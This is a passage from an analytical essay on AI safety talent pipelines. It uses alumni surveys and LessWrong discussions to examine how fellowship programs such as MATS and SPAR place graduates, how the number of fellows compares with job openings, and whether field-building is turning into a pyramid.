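| Kairos programs, including SPAR | About 80 people in full-time jobs | Not given | Not given |
| Talos | 70% of alumni | 58 of 83 | Not given |

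All of these programs counted their own graduates, and none of the figures separates organizers from everyone else. Christopher Clay's count from LinkedIn is independent, but it doesn't separate them either. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, he preliminarily estimates that around 80 percent of former fellows still work in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He thinks his 647 profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni. If everyone he missed had left the field, the true share would be 27 to 40 percent. It is very unlikely that all of them left, but a commenter noted that MATS claimed 446 alumni while Clay had found 218, and suspected that many of the missing alumni had left the field and no longer thought MATS worth listing.

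The best evidence on how many fellows become organizers may be a remark Kairos and Constellation made when they announced their residency for generalists. They acknowledged that some people from research fellowships had taken other kinds of jobs, but said that "anecdotally this is rare". They were arguing that the field needed more organizers, so they had a reason to play down how many it already produced. Still, they work with many of these programs, and they would have a very different impression if most of the people the field recruited became recruiters themselves.

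### What graduates would have done anyway

None of the 17 programs had published a comparison with people who didn't take part. Thomas-Walters was struck that 30 percent of the alumni in MATS's 2024 survey would have joined without a stipend. She argued that such motivated people are the most likely to have gone into research without the program. MATS may therefore be good at picking future researchers but be taking credit for producing them.

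She also pointed out that a placement adds to the field only if the graduate wouldn't have got there otherwise and the employer wouldn't have found someone equally good. Programs sometimes ask graduates about the first condition, but almost nobody asks employers about the second.

Thomas-Walters proposed a cheap way to test the first. The programs score their applicants and reject most, so they could compare people who barely got in with people who barely missed the cutoff. Applicants' ranking near the cutoff is close to random, so a large difference in later careers would probably come from the program. Most cohorts are too small for this, so several programs would need to pool their data. Her main outcome would be whether someone works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision.

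Kidd answered in the comments that MATS mainly tries to speed people up, which it can do even if they would have entered the field anyway. He said Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. When a commenter with a background in global health suggested choosing at random among the best applicants for one round, Kidd objected that the field has only a few years and that slightly worse fellows could hurt it. This is a reasonable objection to a lottery, but it doesn't apply to Thomas-Walters's design, which uses decisions the programs have already made.

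The same study could address the pyramid charge if it also recorded what job each person does. Suppose 60 percent of the accepted group and 30 percent of the rejected group work in AI safety after 18 months (both figures are invented). If the whole difference came from organizing jobs, the program would look successful by Thomas-Walters's measure and would also be doing what critics accuse it of.

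### More fellows than openings

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field a year earlier. Kairos and Constellation gave the same range shortly before her review came out, so the estimates may not be independent.

In Clay's data, 21.5 percent of fellows had done more than one fellowship, and 12.4 percent had done one before the fellowship he was looking at. If the same share of 2026 graduates had done one before, about 1,750 to 2,200 of them are doing their first. The real number of first-time fellows is probably lower, since people are less likely to list a beginners' program on LinkedIn, and one round of SPAR alone has over 500 places.

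Some programs' fellows go on to another fellowship more often than others. Of the fellows from ERA, a research program in Cambridge, 20 percent did another one afterwards, compared with 19 percent from Talos and 7 percent from MATS. Clay was surprised that ERA seemed to lead to other programs, because it is about as competitive as most of them. One commenter had found that about 10 percent of each MATS cohort were returning fellows, and compared this to students doing several internships before they graduate.

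If the field has 1,100 people, McAleese's figure, and loses a tenth of them each year but still grows by 21 to 40 percent, it would have room for about 340 to 550 new people a year. First-time fellows would outnumber those openings by at least three to one, and perhaps by six to one, even before counting applicants who never did a fellowship.

But the field may be much bigger than McAleese's count. Kairos and Constellation refer to "a few thousand researchers". If the field has 3,000 people and grows at the same rate, there would be 930 to 1,500 openings and a ratio of about 1.2 to 2.4. Many fellows also go back to university and won't look for a job for a year or more. The surplus could therefore be severe or fairly mild.

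Whatever the field's size, the fellowships probably can't all match the 80 percent that MATS reports. If 80 percent of even 1,750 newcomers found work in a field of 1,100 people, the field would more than double in a year. Żurek also doubts that the 80 percent applies to fellowships in general, and expects short and remote programs to do worse.

She reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, based on research she hadn't yet published. The best-known programs are less selective. MATS made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or 5.5 percent, and SPAR expected to accept more than 8 percent. A low acceptance rate also makes each newcomer's prospects look worse than they are. Someone who applies to ten programs that each accept 3 percent would have about a one in four chance of getting into at least one if the decisions were independent, though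 they aren't, because an applicant's weaknesses count against them at every program.

Żurek found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. Some evidently think they have run out of good applicants. She suspects they also reject good applicants by chance, because selection methods predict performance only moderately well and reviewers with thousands of applications can't spend long on each.

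### Kidd's growth rates

Kidd writes in *AI safety undervalues founders* that applications to mentor at MATS grow 2.2-fold a year, applications from would-be fellows 1.8-fold, and the number of working researchers 1.25-fold. If these rates held for three years, mentor applications would grow nearly elevenfold and fellow applications nearly sixfold, but the number of researchers would only about double.

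He doesn't give the counts behind these rates, and the first has changed a lot. In the November 2025 version of the post, he wrote that mentor applications were growing 1.5-fold, more slowly than fellow applications, but in the current version they are growing faster than fellow applications.

The rates show that interest in the field is growing faster than employment, but applications don't measure how many people finish training. If MATS had kept the same number of places while applications grew 1.8-fold, its acceptance rate would have fallen from 4.3 percent in summer 2025 to about 2.4 percent a year later. It rose to 5.5 percent, so MATS must have added places or applications must have grown more slowly. The number of trained people looking for jobs depends on how many places programs add, which Kidd's figures don't include.

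It seems odd that mentor applications to MATS have grown while employers say they lack supervisors. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27 percent for winter 2026. Perhaps many of the applicants aren't good enough. But mentoring a fellow for 12 weeks is also much easier than employing one, since MATS pays the fellow and provides a research manager. A researcher with time for a summer project may not have the time or money to manage someone for years.

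### Why employers prefer experienced people

The main evidence for the shortage of supervisors is MATS's own set of 23 interviews, mentioned earlier. John Teichman of MATS conducted all of them in the last quarter of 2025 and analyzed them himself. He describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. MATS chose which organizations to interview, and few of the interviews were about governance.

According to the interviewees, a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, even when there is money to hire more. Employers therefore look for people who can choose their own problems and work almost alone from the start. They trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague they know, far more than credentials or even publications. Fellowships matter so much for hiring because they give a mentor three months to watch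 someone work. Some employers thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials to test more people.

Caps on staff numbers also limited hiring at some larger organizations that could have managed more people. AI companies mostly use their own engineers to fill jobs that involve putting safety research into products, so former fellows rarely get them.

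The interviewees also expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years. Junior engineers often accept badly designed AI-written code that experienced engineers would catch. Most of the technical organizations thought people who can start new lines of research would become more valuable. They also wanted more "Amplifiers", people who manage projects and help researchers work together.

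MATS works with about 100 mentors in each cohort. If it published how many of them are former fellows, readers could see whether the shortage of supervisors is easing.

### Generalists and the Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation claim that generalists are even scarcer than good researchers. They say that a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while non-research jobs get hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements. They base this on conversations with about 30 senior leaders and on their own hiring. They count only about seven fellowships for people outside research and estimate that Pathfinder and a similar program at Constellation together lead to only five to ten hires of field-building generalists a year.

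If these figures are roughly right, the answer to Thomas-Walters's question about employers depends on the kind of job. The field gains little when a fellow gets a research job that 30 other people could have done, but it gains nearly one additional worker when a generalist fills a post that would have stayed empty.

Żurek agrees that generalists are hard to find, but her evidence overlaps with theirs. She relied on anecdotes, unpublished data and interviews with five senior operations professionals. She warns that much of her review comes from a few prolific sources, particularly Kidd and MATS. She also found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders.

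Żurek wrote that there are almost no groups of experienced field-builders outside AI safety. When a commenter questioned this, she replied that such people exist but are hard to reach and work under other job titles. Another commenter found the claim astounding, since the environmental, labor and other movements have tens of thousands of paid organizers. This matters for the pyramid charge because a field that hires organizers from other movements can fill its vacancies without turning its own recruits into organizers. Żurek thinks even a junior field-builder needs to understand AI safety deeply and have many contacts in it, which makes hiring from outside much harder.

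Kairos and Constellation responded with the Generator Residency. It ran for three months from June 2026, with funding for each resident's project and mentors from organizations such as Redwood and METR. The organizers hope that most residents who want a job will find one within 12 months, so the results won't be complete until August 2027.

A defender can describe the residency as a small correction. Its first cohort had 27 people, about one for every 80 research fellows. Many of the jobs it prepares people for aren't in recruiting. A chief of staff at Redwood, for example, supports research. One project the program suggested, a fund to pay for independent researchers' computing, would help people already in the field.

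A critic would instead compare the 27 with the number of organizers. If all 27 went into field-building, they would add roughly three to five times as many people as the existing routes supply in a year. MATS now also has a track for founders and field-builders, and Kairos and Constellation call the residency only a first step. Programs that train organizers need people to run them, and the programs' own graduates are the obvious candidates.

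One of the arguments for the residency also weakens the case for recruiting. Kairos and Constellation think that additional researchers are becoming less valuable, especially those outside the top 10 percent. If so, an organizer who brings in more average researchers achieves less than the multiplier argument assumes. Their argument is much stronger for generalists who make existing researchers more productive, or who bring in people for policy and communications. We would need to know where the 27 work a year from now, and whether their employers mainly produce research or more training, to tell which reading is right.

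### People who got stuck

The accounts in this part are anecdotes, from people who chose to describe their difficulties. They can't show how common such experiences are.

*Stop Applying And Get To Work* is a LessWrong essay by someone who started moving into AI safety full-time in March 2025. They concentrated on applying for jobs and fellowships for about seven months, and came to think that entry-level positions were practically impossible for entry-level people to get. The essay advises people with enough savings to stop applying and offer free help to existing projects.

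Another newcomer finished Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for people who haven't started university, and expected the next step to be fairly easy, but spent six months applying to fellowships without success. A commenter replied that beginners normally take an introductory course and then an unpaid program like SPAR, and said it was a shame nobody had made this clear. Experienced people get stuck too. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, more than they would expect for a higher position in another industry.

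A commenter on the LessWrong essay blamed the field's recruiting. In the commenter's account, a student group tells a young person that hardly anyone works on the problem and that they should make a career of it, and then their applications keep failing. The commenter wanted recruiters to be honest about job prospects. Another commenter said that there isn't enough money, and that training people faster wouldn't help because there aren't many senior jobs either. A third thought that money was fairly plentiful and that mentors and people who can judge projects were scarcer.

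Two cases in the same discussion come close to the pattern critics might expect, in which people who can't get research jobs drift into organizing, though neither person is described as a failed researcher. One commenter couldn't afford to work unpaid full-time, so they organized mentoring programs and led an AI Safety Camp project part-time while still applying for jobs. Another had handed a volunteer helper control of an organization that maintains online resources for newcomers. The essay's writer went into policy, which is direct work, and came to favor an international treaty on AI.

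### The six signs so far

The available evidence on the six signs described earlier is uneven:

| Sign | Evidence | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Organizer share | Estimates for recent years conflict | Unclear |
| Graduates' jobs | At least 56 of 72 MATS respondents did research in 2024 | Growth phase, but from one program's old data |
| Graduates per opening | Probably more new fellows than openings in 2026, while programs expand | Self-perpetuation, if the ratio keeps rising |
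| Outside hiring | AI companies and governments employ many MATS alumni | Growth phase, though most of Clay's fellows work at nonprofits |
| Organizers moving into direct work | No count of professional organizers | Unmeasured |
| Programs that close after poor placement | No record of closures and their causes | Unmeasured |

Kidd's promise in 2023 that jobs would follow has partly come true, since some employers have hired many MATS alumni. The ratio of graduates to openings is the most worrying sign, but we have no comparable figure for 2024 or 2025, so we can't tell whether it is rising. The ratio could also be high for a few years in a healthy field if programs expanded before employers did.

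Evidence on the second sign would be the easiest to improve. MATS could add an organizer category to its new impact analysis and report it by cohort. If 5 percent of the 2022 fellows and 15 percent of the 2025 fellows had become organizers, the critics would have their first real evidence of a trend.
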